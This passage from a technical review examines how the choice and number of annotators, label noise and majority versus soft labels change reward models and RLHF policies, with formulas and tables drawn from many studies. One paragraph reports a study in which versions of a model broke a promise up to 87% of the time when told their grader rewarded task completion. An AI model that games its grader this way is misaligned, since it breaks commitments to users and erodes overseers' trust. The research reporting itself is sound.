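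The developer could also use the same votes to simulate hiring a new pool, by randomly dividing the 227 annotators into halves and training one model on each half's votes. If a comparison's four annotators fall into the halves independently, all four end up in the same half with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8. The other seven-eighths of the comparisons, about 6,900, would have at least one vote from each half, so both models could train on these comparisons without sharing any annotators.

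As a control, the developer would train two more models on the same 6,900 comparisons, drawing a different annotation of each comparison for each model from the whole pool. The models in each pair would share no annotations, but only the first pair, trained on separate halves of the pool, would also share no annotators. If the first pair differs more, lasting personal tastes are the likely cause. All 227 annotators worked on one project with one set of instructions, so a pool from another vendor could differ by more than this experiment would suggest.

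## Do differences between reward models carry over to the policy?

A small difference between two reward models can lead to a large difference between the policies trained with them, especially where the starting model has no strong preference. In experiments, policies changed with the reward model's seed and with the training data. None of these experiments had a new sample of human annotators label the same comparisons, so how much of the change comes from the annotators has to be inferred.

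### From a reward gap to a choice

For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the best policy under the KL penalty satisfies

log[π(A)/π(B)] = log[π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β

Suppose the gap r(A) − r(B) is larger by d in a second reward model than in the first. The starting model's term is the same for both policies, so their log-odds of writing A rather than B differ by d/β. The table shows how often the second policy writes A if the first writes A and B equally often.

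| Shift d in the reward gap | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 52% | 62% | 73% |
| 0.16 | 58% | 83% | 96% |

In the linear model, the standard deviation was 0.16 for a feature that matters in only 200 comparisons. At β = 0.1, about a third of redraws would therefore push an even choice past 83 to 17 in one direction or the other.

The same shift matters much less where the policy already strongly prefers one response. If it writes A 99% of the time, a shift of 0.16 at β = 0.1 changes that to 95% or 99.8%, depending on its direction. A run that stops short of the optimum may also show smaller changes.

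### Why selection favors a reward model's errors

A developer can also use a reward model without training a policy on it. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring response will then be overrated by 1.77 points on average, because it is the one with the largest error.

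Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes overrated responses more likely. Banerjee and colleagues illustrate this with an example of three possible responses, where the worst one has the least certain score. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy rewards and optimized a policy for each set. Of these policies, 39% did worse than picking a response at random.

Eisenstein and colleagues had each reward model select the best of n summaries, then scored the selected summaries with other reward models trained on the same labels. At the largest model size, the selecting model's average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.45 for the best of 16. Reward models with a different fine-tuning seed gave the selected summaries an average of 2.26, a gain 89% as large. Those with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.02, a gain 76% as large.

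These percentages are almost the same for the best of 4 and the best of 64, and a simple model explains why. Let c² be the variance of the part of the score that two reward models share, and e² the variance of the part specific to each. If both parts follow a normal distribution, the other model confirms a share of the gain equal to

c² / (c² + e²)

whatever n is. About 11% of the variance in scores among candidate summaries is therefore specific to the fine-tuning seed. The same share is the correlation between the two models' scores. At a correlation of 0.89, they should pick different winners from a pair in arccos(0.89)/π, or 15%, of cases, which is close to the 14.1% that Eisenstein and colleagues observed. The shared part of the score is not necessarily correct, since it includes any errors that both models make.

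When there are more responses to choose from, more of them score close to the best one, so two reward models pick different responses more often. The table shows how often this happened with the largest models.

| Responses to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seed | Helpfulness, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
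| 2 | 14% | 22% | 14% | 19% |
| 4 | 26% | 38% | 25% | 33% |
| 16 | 43% | 60% | 45% | 56% |
| 32 | 50% | 68% | 53% | 66% |

When scoring 16 responses, reward models from different pretraining seeds ranked different responses first more than half the time, on both tasks and at all three sizes. Changing only the fine-tuning seed changed the top response 30–45% of the time. Many of these changes probably matter little to the user, because the other response also scored well.

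If redrawing annotators further lowers the correlation between reward models, their best-of-n choices will also differ more often. In the invented result for the MultiPref experiment, new labels raised disagreement on pairs from 12% to 18%. Under the same normal model, the share of score variance specific to one reward model would rise from about 7% to 16%. The share of the apparent gain that disappears when another reward model scores the same responses would therefore more than double.

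### Policies trained on different reward models

Reinforcement learning moves the policy toward responses that its own reward model scores highly, but other reward models may score them lower. During training on the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly sampled five summaries per prompt and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, most of all when the KL penalty was weak. It was also lower between models with different pretraining seeds than between models that shared one.

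In their helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses are in list format, so the labels give little reason to favor lists. Yet when they trained policies on five reward models with different pretraining seeds, three of the policies wrote lists in roughly half of their answers. On summaries, by contrast, all five reward models led to longer text. Comparing runs can't reveal a habit that all the reward models encourage, because it will appear in every run.

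In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment closer to a redraw. Eisenstein and colleagues report that Bai's team trained two reward models on non-overlapping parts of their preference data, then used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it. As the policy moved away from its starting point, both reward models' scores improved, but they diverged from each other. Each part of the data contained different comparisons, so we can't attribute the divergence to the annotators. Both reward models also started from base models with the same pretraining data, which probably made them more alike.

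Banerjee and colleagues kept the labels the same and trained policies with PPO on 20 reward models that differed only in their final layer. They fixed the PPO seed and judged the policies with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. The share of policies that ended up no better than the starting model grew when they let the policies move further from it. For the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the share rose from 16% near the starting model to 38% at the loosest limit. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it rose from 28% to 64%.

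For most of these limits, some final layers led to a better policy and others to a worse one. But each result is an average over only 128 prompts, so chance may have decided some close cases. The runs also had different KL divergence targets. The reward models were weak, with an average accuracy of 58.6% on held-out comparisons, and stronger ones might do less damage. The number of Qwen runs is also unclear, because the text gives 20 for most limits while a table gives between 60 and 69.

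In another set of runs, Banerjee and colleagues subtracted a baseline from each reward and divided the result by the variance of the other 19 models' scores, which gives less weight to responses those models disagree about. The share of Qwen policies that did no better than the starting model fell to between 5% and 7%. This suggests much of the damage came from responses the reward models disagreed about.

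### Noisy labels and over-optimization

Over-optimization occurs when a policy's score from its reward model keeps rising while people's opinion of its responses gets worse. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether variation in the labels contributes to it. The team collected preferences from crowd workers on about 10,000 instructions and also simulated annotators with language models. One simulation used a single GPT-4 prompt for every label. The other used 13 simulated annotators with different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random.

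With the human labels, further optimization improved the responses up to a point and then made them worse. The same happened with the 13 noisy annotators, but not with the single GPT-4 prompt. This over-optimization was strongest when Dubois and colleagues combined the 13 annotators with the random flips, and it also seemed to occur with the flips alone. Inconsistent labels may therefore be enough to cause it, even if annotators have no lasting differences in taste.

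Flipping a quarter of the labels is severe because it halves every majority's lead over 50%, turning a preference of 80 to 20 into 65 to 35. For closely divided preferences, the random variation in the votes stays about the same, so a developer needs about four times as many comparisons for the same precision. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models careless annotators as people who choose at random, so a 25% flip rate means that annotators are careless on half of all comparisons. The paper also cites several studies that found noise rates above 20% in preference data.

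In *AlpacaFarm*, a single human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 43% for the noisy simulated annotators and 10% for GPT-4. People then compared the trained policies' answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The policy trained on noisy simulated labels won 43% of the time, about the same as the starting model's 44%, while the policy trained on GPT-4's labels won 50%.

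But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the policy trained on human labels did best, at 55%, even though those labels were far noisier than GPT-4's. Human judges may have preferred a policy trained on human preferences. The labels from the single GPT-4 prompt and from the 13 simulated annotators may also reflect different preferences, so the gap between 43% and 50% may not be due to noise alone.

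If random labels cause over-optimization, redrawing them should change which mistakes a policy learns to exploit. Each draw would give the reward model different random errors, and each policy would move toward the responses its own reward model overrates. Dubois and colleagues did not train on a second draw of labels to test this.

### Policies trained on different data

Sahu and Pandey trained an agent that operates a computer on three different batches of data, using the same eight seeds for each. In each of three tasks, the agent had to learn an action it usually missed. On the hardest task, clicking a filter on a job site, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance in how often the agent took the correct action, compared with 16–22% on the other two. The seed never accounted for more than about 10%.

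Much of the remaining variance came from differences between runs that neither the batch nor the seed explained. In a related test on the hardest task, the same configuration succeeded 5% of the time after one training run and 86% after another.

The 48% is a rough estimate because it rests on only three batches. It also measures the effect of new training examples, not new annotators, because each batch contained different screens and an AI model supplied the correct action for all of them. The batches differed mainly in how many useful corrections they contained. Reassigning annotators leaves the examples unchanged, so its effect could be much smaller.

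In Sahu and Pandey's results, subsampling a single batch halved the spread on the hardest task and removed the worst failures. None of the 24 runs on subsamples had a success rate below 10%, while 3 of 10 runs on fresh data did. Resampling the four votes per comparison in MultiPref could similarly miss rare failures that new annotators would cause.

How far a policy follows its training data also depends on the training method. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* mixes survey answers from two demographic groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in 11 proportions from 0% to 100%. On questions the training data covered, all five training sequences made the model favor the majority side by more than its share of the data. Sequences that ended in DPO exaggerated the imbalance more than those that ended in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses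 to the same prompt.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* suggests a reason. DPO keeps pushing the model toward the chosen answer, while GRPO learns only from differences in reward between the answers it samples, so it learns less once the model almost always gives the same answer. If this holds for ordinary preference data, redrawing the annotators may have a larger effect under DPO than under GRPO when it changes the result of a close vote.

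As one group's share of the answers rose, the model's preference on questions outside the training data changed most between 30% and 70%, then leveled off. Chance also influences labels most in this range. For example, if 40 comparisons touch on an evenly divided issue and votes are independent, the share of votes for one side has a standard deviation of about eight percentage points across redraws. However, the experiment used each group's majority answer, not individual annotators' votes.

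A preference from earlier training can also persist. When the model already favored one group, another round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mix removed that preference, but DPO on a balanced mix left it nearly unchanged. If people's judgments also shaped an earlier stage, a developer who redraws the votes only for a final DPO stage may therefore underestimate the annotators' total influence.

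Reinforcement learning may also teach a model to pay attention to what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about the grader. In one test, the model had to either keep a promise or complete a task. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

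These versions had no safety training, and the researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader rather than the grader itself. The results still suggest another way that differences between reward models could affect a policy. If a model learns what its grader rewards and applies this to new tasks, a peculiarity of one reward model could influence behavior which that reward model never scored.

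### Biases that annotators share

DPO can also turn a modest preference among annotators into a very strong one in the policy. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (*BA-DPO*, 2026) measured this by adding signatures to existing responses, using first names associated with women or men and with black or white people. They simulated 60 annotators with known biases toward some of the names, and had four of them vote on each pair of responses. Before DPO, the models signed with names from each group about equally often.

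After ordinary DPO, the smaller of the two main models signed with a woman's name 96% of the time and with a name associated with black people 99% of the time. The votes were much less one-sided. When two responses differed only in whether the name was associated with black or white people, the favored response got about 67% of votes, a margin of 0.70 logits. DPO increased the policy's preference by 4.6 logits, as the formula would predict for a β of about 0.15.

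Their method, bias-adjusted DPO, gives annotator k a bias parameter θₖ for a feature that the developer names in advance. The loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ(u + θₖ × Δ)

where u is the difference in implicit reward from the DPO loss. Δ is 1 if only the chosen response has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. When an annotator's known bias already explains a vote, that vote changes the policy less. A vote against the annotator's own bias changes it more.

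This removed 81–95% of the shift caused by DPO. A single bias parameter shared by all annotators worked about as well as separate ones. The policy gets no information about who cast each vote, so it can learn the annotators' common leaning but not each person's deviation from it. The separate parameters did recover individual biases accurately, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true values, so they could help a developer find annotators with unusual tastes.

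The votes alone can't show whether a shared preference is a bias or a sign of quality. Raising every θₖ by the same amount and lowering the reward for the feature by that amount leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. So the developer has to decide how common the feature should be. Ferrara and colleagues kept its frequency close to that of the starting model.

They also tested the method on MultiPref's 227 real annotators. Ordinary DPO made answers 96 tokens longer in the smaller model and 68 tokens longer in the larger one, and the adjustment removed about half of the increase. Annotators favored formatted responses about as strongly as long ones, and the implicit reward learned this preference. In the smaller model, it predicted votes 6.6 percentage points better when the two responses differed in formatting than when they did not. Yet DPO barely changed how often the policy used formatting.

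Ferrara and colleagues trained each version with three seeds, so their error bars cover variation between seeds but not between sets of annotators. Their simulation allows a rough estimate of the latter, since individual biases within each of its three groups of annotators have a standard deviation of 0.8 logits. If a developer hired 60 new people in the same proportions from each group, their average bias would have a standard deviation of 0.8/√60, or about 0.10 logits. At a β of 0.15, a shift of that size could move a policy from an even split between two kinds of names to about 67 to 33, but it would move a policy already at 99% by less than a percentage point.

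## How fast does the variance fall as more annotators judge each item?

Having k annotators instead of one judge each comparison makes the labels depend less on who those annotators happen to be. The size of the reduction depends on whether the developer combines their votes into a soft label, which keeps the share of votes for each response, or a majority label, which keeps only the winner.

### Soft labels and majority labels

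Suppose a share p of the pool prefers response A, and a panel of k randomly chosen annotators vote independently. The soft label then has variance

p(1 − p)/k

so three votes cut the variance to a third, however the pool splits. A majority label is A with probability

q = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over all j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j annotators out of k. With three annotators and p = 0.7, q is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.784. Two independent panels give different majority labels with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 34% here. The table shows this probability for other splits and panel sizes.

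| Split in the pool | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 18% | 5.4% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| 70–30 | 42% | 34% | 27% | 14% |
| 60–40 | 48% | 46% | 43% | 37% |
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When 90% of the pool agree, the variance of a majority label falls faster than that of a soft label. Five votes reduce the majority label's variance to 9% of its single-vote value, and the soft label's to 20%. When the pool is closely split, extra votes barely improve the majority label. At 60–40, it takes about 65 votes for the panel's majority to match the pool's 95% of the time.

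If a coin flip breaks ties, a majority label is no more reliable with an even number of votes than with one vote fewer. A panel of two picks A with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as a single annotator. Four votes are likewise no better than three, so MultiPref's fourth annotation would add nothing to a majority label if annotators always named a winner, though it would still improve a soft label.

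Majority labels also change what the reward model learns. In the linear model with 200 comparisons that all split about 72–28, the best weight under soft labels is 0.96 logits for every k. With majority labels, training fits the panel's probability q instead of p, so the weight grows with panel size.

| Votes per comparison | Soft labels: weight (standard deviation) | Majority labels: weight (standard deviation) |
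|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 (0.16) | 0.96 (0.16) |
| 3 | 0.96 (0.09) | 1.47 (0.18) |
| 5 | 0.96 (0.07) | 1.87 (0.21) |

Under majority labels, the standard deviation rises, but it falls as a share of the weight, from 16% to 11%. The preference is less likely to reverse sign, but its strength varies more between redraws. Since the policy's log-odds depend on the reward divided by β, a developer who switches to majority labels without changing β would get a more extreme policy, and its log-odds would vary more.

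All of this assumes independent votes. In the earlier example with 40 annotators, collecting three votes per comparison from the same pool reduces the standard deviation due to independent variation from 0.5 to 0.3 percentage points. The 1.6 points due to differences in taste don't change, so if the developer then hired a new pool, the result would vary almost as much as with single votes.

### The reliability of a panel

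Researchers who average several ratings often describe the result by its reliability, the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items. If V is the variance between items and E is the variance of a single rating around its item's average, a single rating has reliability V/(V + E). Averaging k ratings divides E by k, and a little algebra gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

R(k) = k × R(1) / (1 + (k − 1) × R(1))

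Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that researchers usually report R(1) even when they use only averaged ratings. They define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two repetitions of the whole procedure with k raters each. To measure it directly, they twice repeated WordSim-353, a dataset of 353 word pairs that people rate for similarity, with 13 ratings per pair each time. Reliability between the two repetitions was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula predicts 0.946 for the averages.

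The weighted kappas that *Diverging Preferences* reports can serve as R(1), because this version of kappa is equivalent to the reliability coefficient in the formula. MultiPref's kappa of 0.268 gives a reliability of 0.52 with three annotators and 0.65 with five, and reaching 0.9 would take 25. HelpSteer2, with a kappa of 0.389, would need 15 annotators to reach 0.9. These figures apply to averages of graded preferences.

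Wong and Paritosh know of no such formula for majority votes. No formula can work from the agreement rate alone, as the two earlier example datasets with 28% disagreement show. In both, three votes per comparison reduce the variance of soft labels to a third. But if every comparison splits 83–17, the share of majority labels that differ between two panels falls from 28% to 14% with three votes and 7% with five. If annotators are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly divided on the rest, that share stays at 28%. A developer therefore needs to know how disagreement is distributed across comparisons before deciding whether majority labels will help.

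### From labels to trained models

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked out how fast a trained classifier improves with the number of labels per item. In their model, all annotators share the same linear rule and differ only by random error. The direction of the fitted weight vector determines which answer the classifier picks, and its length determines how confident the classifier is.

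When the model is correct and each item has k labels, the variance of the weight vector's direction falls as 1/k if training uses every label, but only as 1/√k if it uses majority labels. To halve the standard deviation, a developer would need 4 labels per item when training on every label and about 16 when training on majority labels. As panels grow, majority labels on clear items become nearly certain, and most of the remaining randomness comes from items that closely divide annotators. Majority labels also make the weight vector too long by a factor that grows as √k, so the classifier is overconfident. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, classifiers trained on majority labels were less well calibrated and made more errors.

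Majority labels do better than using every label when the model is wrong, for example because annotators make errors at different rates. The variance of the direction then still falls as 1/√k with majority labels, but stops falling with k if training uses every label. However, Cheng and colleagues count variation from the choice of items as well as from the labels, and with unlimited labels per item, only the choice of items is still random. Redrawing the annotators on fixed comparisons would not change the items, so this drawback of using every label matters less for assignment variance than for accuracy in general.

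### Twelve pathologists

In the most direct training experiment, Wilm, Bertram and colleagues (2020, *How Many Annotators Do We Need?*) asked twelve veterinary pathologists to mark every dividing cell in images of 50 dog tumors. The number of dividing cells helps predict how a tumor will develop, but pathologists often disagree about which cells are dividing. One marked 1,324 cells and another 4,412.

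The team trained each detector on 35 of the images, used 5 to choose between versions of the model, and tested on the remaining 10. They counted a cell in the test images as dividing if at least seven of the twelve pathologists had marked it. They first trained on each pathologist's labels separately, then on the majority labels of randomly chosen groups of pathologists. The table shows the detectors' F1 scores, which combine the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that were correct. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the scores.

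| Pathologists | Training runs | Median F1 | Lowest and highest | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per set of labels | 0.726 | 0.625–0.763 | 0.038 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.750 | 0.728–0.769 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.749 | 0.729–0.777 | 0.017 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.756 | 0.730–0.765 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.763 | 0.745–0.771 | 0.008 |
| 11 | 10 | 0.763 | 0.746–0.769 | 0.010 |

Using three pathologists instead of one cut the spread by more than half, and using seven or more cut it to about a quarter. Wilm and colleagues conclude that using a few accurate pathologists may best balance performance and effort.

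With only ten runs, an interquartile range has a standard error of more than a third of its value, so the differences between panels of three and eleven could be luck. The drop from one pathologist to several is more convincing, because all five larger panel sizes show it. (It is unclear how many single-pathologist runs there were: the published table lists 18 sets of three, although only twelve pathologists took part.)

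Much of the remaining spread probably comes from the random image patches and random starting weights used in training, not from the pathologists. Another part of the experiment shows roughly how much these matter. Wilm and colleagues ranked the pathologists by how well they agreed with the overall majority, then trained five detectors on the top three, five on the bottom three, and so on for larger groups. Each group's five detectors used the same pathologists, so only training noise could make their scores differ. The interquartile ranges ran from 0.003 to 0.018, with a median of 0.011. Scores for randomly chosen panels of three or more varied by similar amounts, so the experiment can't separate the pathologists' effect from training noise at those sizes.

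The larger panels are also less informative because they overlap. Any two panels of eleven share at least ten of the twelve pathologists. If a panel's effect were the average of its members' effects, the spread due to pathologists would be one-eleventh as large as for single pathologists, or about 0.003. The same twelve pathologists also determined the test labels, so a larger panel agreed with those labels partly because it included more of the people who determined them.

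Every pathologist labeled every image, which is the biggest difference from preference data. A detector trained on one pathologist's labels learns that person's habits, as a reward model would from a single annotator. Preference datasets usually divide the work among dozens of people, so many personal habits already average out even when each comparison gets one vote. Moving from one pathologist to three tripled both the number of annotators and the votes per item. Tripling only the votes should reduce the variance less if annotators' lasting habits matter.

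### Language models and the number of votes

Kohli varied the number of votes for text classifiers, using soft labels from 3 to 100 annotators per item. No study appears to have repeated this experiment with reward models. Kohli's main dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 3,113 pairs of sentences. Each pair has 100 judgments of whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

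For some models, Kohli published the standard deviation across five random draws of annotators with the seed fixed. The table gives it for two measures. KL divergence measures how far the model's predicted shares are from people's actual votes. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is most uncertain where people disagree most.

| Votes per item | ChaosNLI, KL divergence | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES, entropy correlation |
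|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.021 |

If the standard deviation fell as 1/√k, where k is the number of votes per item, the 0.030 in the third column would become 0.007 at 50 votes, which is what Kohli found. On DICES, the safety dataset, 0.043 should have become 0.011 but was still 0.021. It should have fallen even further, since some DICES conversations have only 58 annotators, and two draws of 50 from the same 58 people are nearly identical. One possible reason is that even small changes in the labels can change how training proceeds. The seed also seems to matter. For the same kind of model on ChaosNLI with three votes, the standard deviation of the entropy correlation was 0.032 under one seed and 0.009 under another, but five draws are too few to tell whether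 that difference is real.

On ChaosNLI, Kohli measured how much of the improvement from majority labels to 100-vote soft labels can be achieved with fewer votes per item. On average, three votes achieve 81% of the improvement in KL divergence, and ten achieve 91%. For entropy correlation, three votes achieve only 51%, and it takes 20 to reach 89%. A few votes usually reveal the most popular answer and its approximate share, but estimating how divided people are takes more. A developer who only wants the model to pick the popular answer could therefore collect far fewer votes than one who wants it to recognize contested questions.

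How the developer combines the votes can matter more than how many there are. The entropy correlation was 0.569 with soft labels from three annotators and 0.482 with majority labels from all 100, so discarding the minority votes lost more information about disagreement than discarding 97% of the annotators. With 100 annotators, soft and majority labels gave almost the same accuracy at predicting the most popular answer (77.8% and 76.9%), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the loss.

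### What majority labels leave out

Majority labels vary less partly because they discard the minority's votes on each item. If 30% of annotators want a disclaimer in medical answers, labels from single annotators favor the disclaimer 30% of the time. Majority labels favor it 16% of the time with panels of five and 8% with panels of eleven.

Taking the majority label for each comparison before training can change which response ranks first. Training on all votes ideally ranks responses by Borda score, their average share of wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that training on majority labels instead leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote.

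Suppose a user asks for feedback on a poem, and the possible responses are a blunt critique, a gentle critique and pure praise. Sixty percent of annotators rank them in that order. The other 40% rank the gentle critique first, the praise second and the blunt critique last. If annotators see each pair equally often, the blunt and gentle critiques win the following shares of their comparisons.

| Votes per comparison | Blunt critique | Gentle critique |
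|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 3, majority label | 65% | 68% |
| 5, majority label | 68% | 66% |

Single votes and soft labels, however many people vote, both favor the gentle critique, which nobody ranks last. With panels of five, majority labels put the blunt critique first, although 40% of annotators like it least. At three and five votes, the leading responses are only two or three points apart, so in a small dataset chance would often decide which one comes first. Adding votes makes each label less random but can make the ranking more sensitive to the remaining randomness.

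Training a reward model on every vote may not make its scores reflect disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every annotation as a separate example. On 500 new comparisons from each dataset, the models scored one response above the other by about as much when annotators disagreed as when they agreed.

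Training on all annotations made the models less confident, but they did not learn which comparisons warranted less confidence. On MultiPref comparisons where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted probability for the model's preferred response fell from 79% to 67%. On comparisons that most annotators called a tie, it fell from 66% to 58%.

The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap identifies strongly contested comparisons. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random strongly contested comparison has a smaller gap than a random comparison from the rest, so guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all annotations. On HelpSteer2, the scores were 0.482 and 0.489. Two much larger public reward models did no better than guessing on MultiPref.

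Two differences may explain why soft labels helped much more in Kohli's experiments than in these. Kohli's classifiers read both sentences together and could predict any division of votes for each pair. A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately, and the difference between the two scores has to represent both how much better one response is and how divided people are. Kohli's data also had up to 100 annotators per pair, while the preference datasets had three to five per comparison.

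Predicting the spread of opinion separately from the average helps. *Diverging Preferences* trained a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each response, which raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2 with no loss of accuracy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests a similar idea in a simulation with five votes per comparison. Its best model, which also trained on extra labels for individual responses, recovered both the average reward and the spread better than a version without those labels.

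### Extra voters and rare bad outcomes

Voting theory offers another way to see how much a second or third vote helps. Fain, Fan and Munagala (2020), in *Concentration of Distortion*, study elections in which only a few randomly chosen voters name their favorite option. They represent voters and options as points in space. Distortion is the chosen option's average distance from all the voters, divided by the smallest such average for any option.

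When one random voter decides, the expected distortion is never more than 3, but rare outcomes can be much worse. Suppose 99% of voters are at option A and 1% are at option B, one unit away. Voters are on average 0.01 units from A and 0.99 from B, so choosing B gives a distortion of 99. A single random voter picks B 1% of the time, so the average distortion is only 1.98. The average squared distortion, which gives more weight to large values, is 99. If three random voters decide by majority, B wins about 0.03% of the time and the average square falls to 3.9. As the minority shrinks further, the average square grows without limit for one voter but stays near 4 for three.

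Fain and colleagues prove a general version of this. In one of their methods, k random voters name their favorites and then everyone votes among those options. In a large electorate, the chance that the winner is more than c times as bad as the best option is at most (11/c)^k, for any c above 11. For c = 22, the bound is 50% with one sampled voter, 12.5% with three and 3% with five. If only the sampled voters take part in the final vote, controlling the k-th power of the distortion (how many times as bad the winner is as the best option) takes 2k − 1 of them instead of k. They also prove that fewer voters would not be enough in either case.

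A reward model averages thousands of votes, so these bounds don't apply to it directly. The closest case is a rare topic on which one annotator judges all the comparisons. That annotator is in effect the single random voter, and the model may learn a view that hardly anyone else holds. Adding two more annotators would make this much less likely, even if it barely changed the average result.

### Errors that more votes can't remove

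More votes bring a reward model closer to what it would learn from the whole population, but that may still be a poor guide to what people want. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyze this error when the number of comparisons goes to infinity and sampling noise disappears. Each user values each response between 0 and 1, and prefers A to B with probability

σ(η × (value of A − value of B))

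where a higher η means that users choose the response they value more with greater consistency. Distortion here is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the trained policy achieves.

For example, suppose η is 5 and 60% of users value A at 0.4 and B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B. Users in the first group vote for A 88% of the time and users in the second almost never do, so A gets 53% of all votes. With enough votes, the reward model reliably scores A higher, and a policy without a KL penalty always writes A. Users then get 0.24 on average, although B would give them 0.40. Collecting more votes only makes this mistake more certain, because a vote records which response a person prefers, not how strongly.

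Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user provides one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is 1.08 for η = 1 and 2.53 for η = 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head votes, achieves this limit. RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad for large η. When the policy also has to stay close to the starting model, RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with η. These are worst cases, and the distortion on real preferences may be much smaller.

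*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulates the same problem with two annotators. One likes iced coffee and supplies 40% of the votes, and the other likes hot coffee and supplies 60%. A model trained on 32,768 comparisons without annotator names learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes. Similarly, a language model wrote many more medium-length sentences when one simulated annotator preferred short sentences and the other preferred long ones. Majority labels from large panels with the same 40–60 mix would instead favor hot coffee and ignore the preference for iced coffee.

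Knowing more about the users can reduce the error. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) reply to Gölz and colleagues in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* by training a policy that can respond differently to different groups of users. They prove that if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, the limit above still holds, whatever the number of comparisons. But when groups differ in their preferences, giving them separate answers can help. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method, compared with 1.28 with Nash learning.

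A developer could also ask each annotator for more than one comparison and record who gave which answer. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each type is, if annotators' preferences have a suitable structure. But the training method has to use that information. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF and Nash learning face the same lower limit on distortion even when every user provides several comparisons.

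## With a fixed budget, what reduces the variance most?

Extra votes make a comparison's label less random, but on a fixed budget they mean the developer can label fewer comparisons. Three votes on each of 4,000 comparisons cost as much as one vote on each of 12,000.

### One vote or several?

Suppose a developer can pay for B votes and collects k votes on each of n comparisons, so B = n × k. The aim is to estimate how often people prefer the longer response. Let t² be the variance of this share between comparisons, since people may want a long answer about the sky and a short one about kilometers. Let s² now be the average variance of one vote on a given comparison. If all votes are independent, the average vote has variance

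t²/n + s²/(n × k) = k × t²/B + s²/B

The first term comes from the choice of comparisons and grows in proportion to k. The second term is the assignment variance, because only it changes when other people judge the same comparisons. It depends on the total number of votes, not on how the developer divides them.

If two annotators disagree on 28% of comparisons, s² is 0.14. If long responses win half of all votes, each vote has a total variance of 0.25, which leaves 0.11 for t². The table shows the resulting standard deviations, in percentage points, for 12,000 votes.

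| Votes per comparison | Comparisons | From the annotators | From the choice of comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

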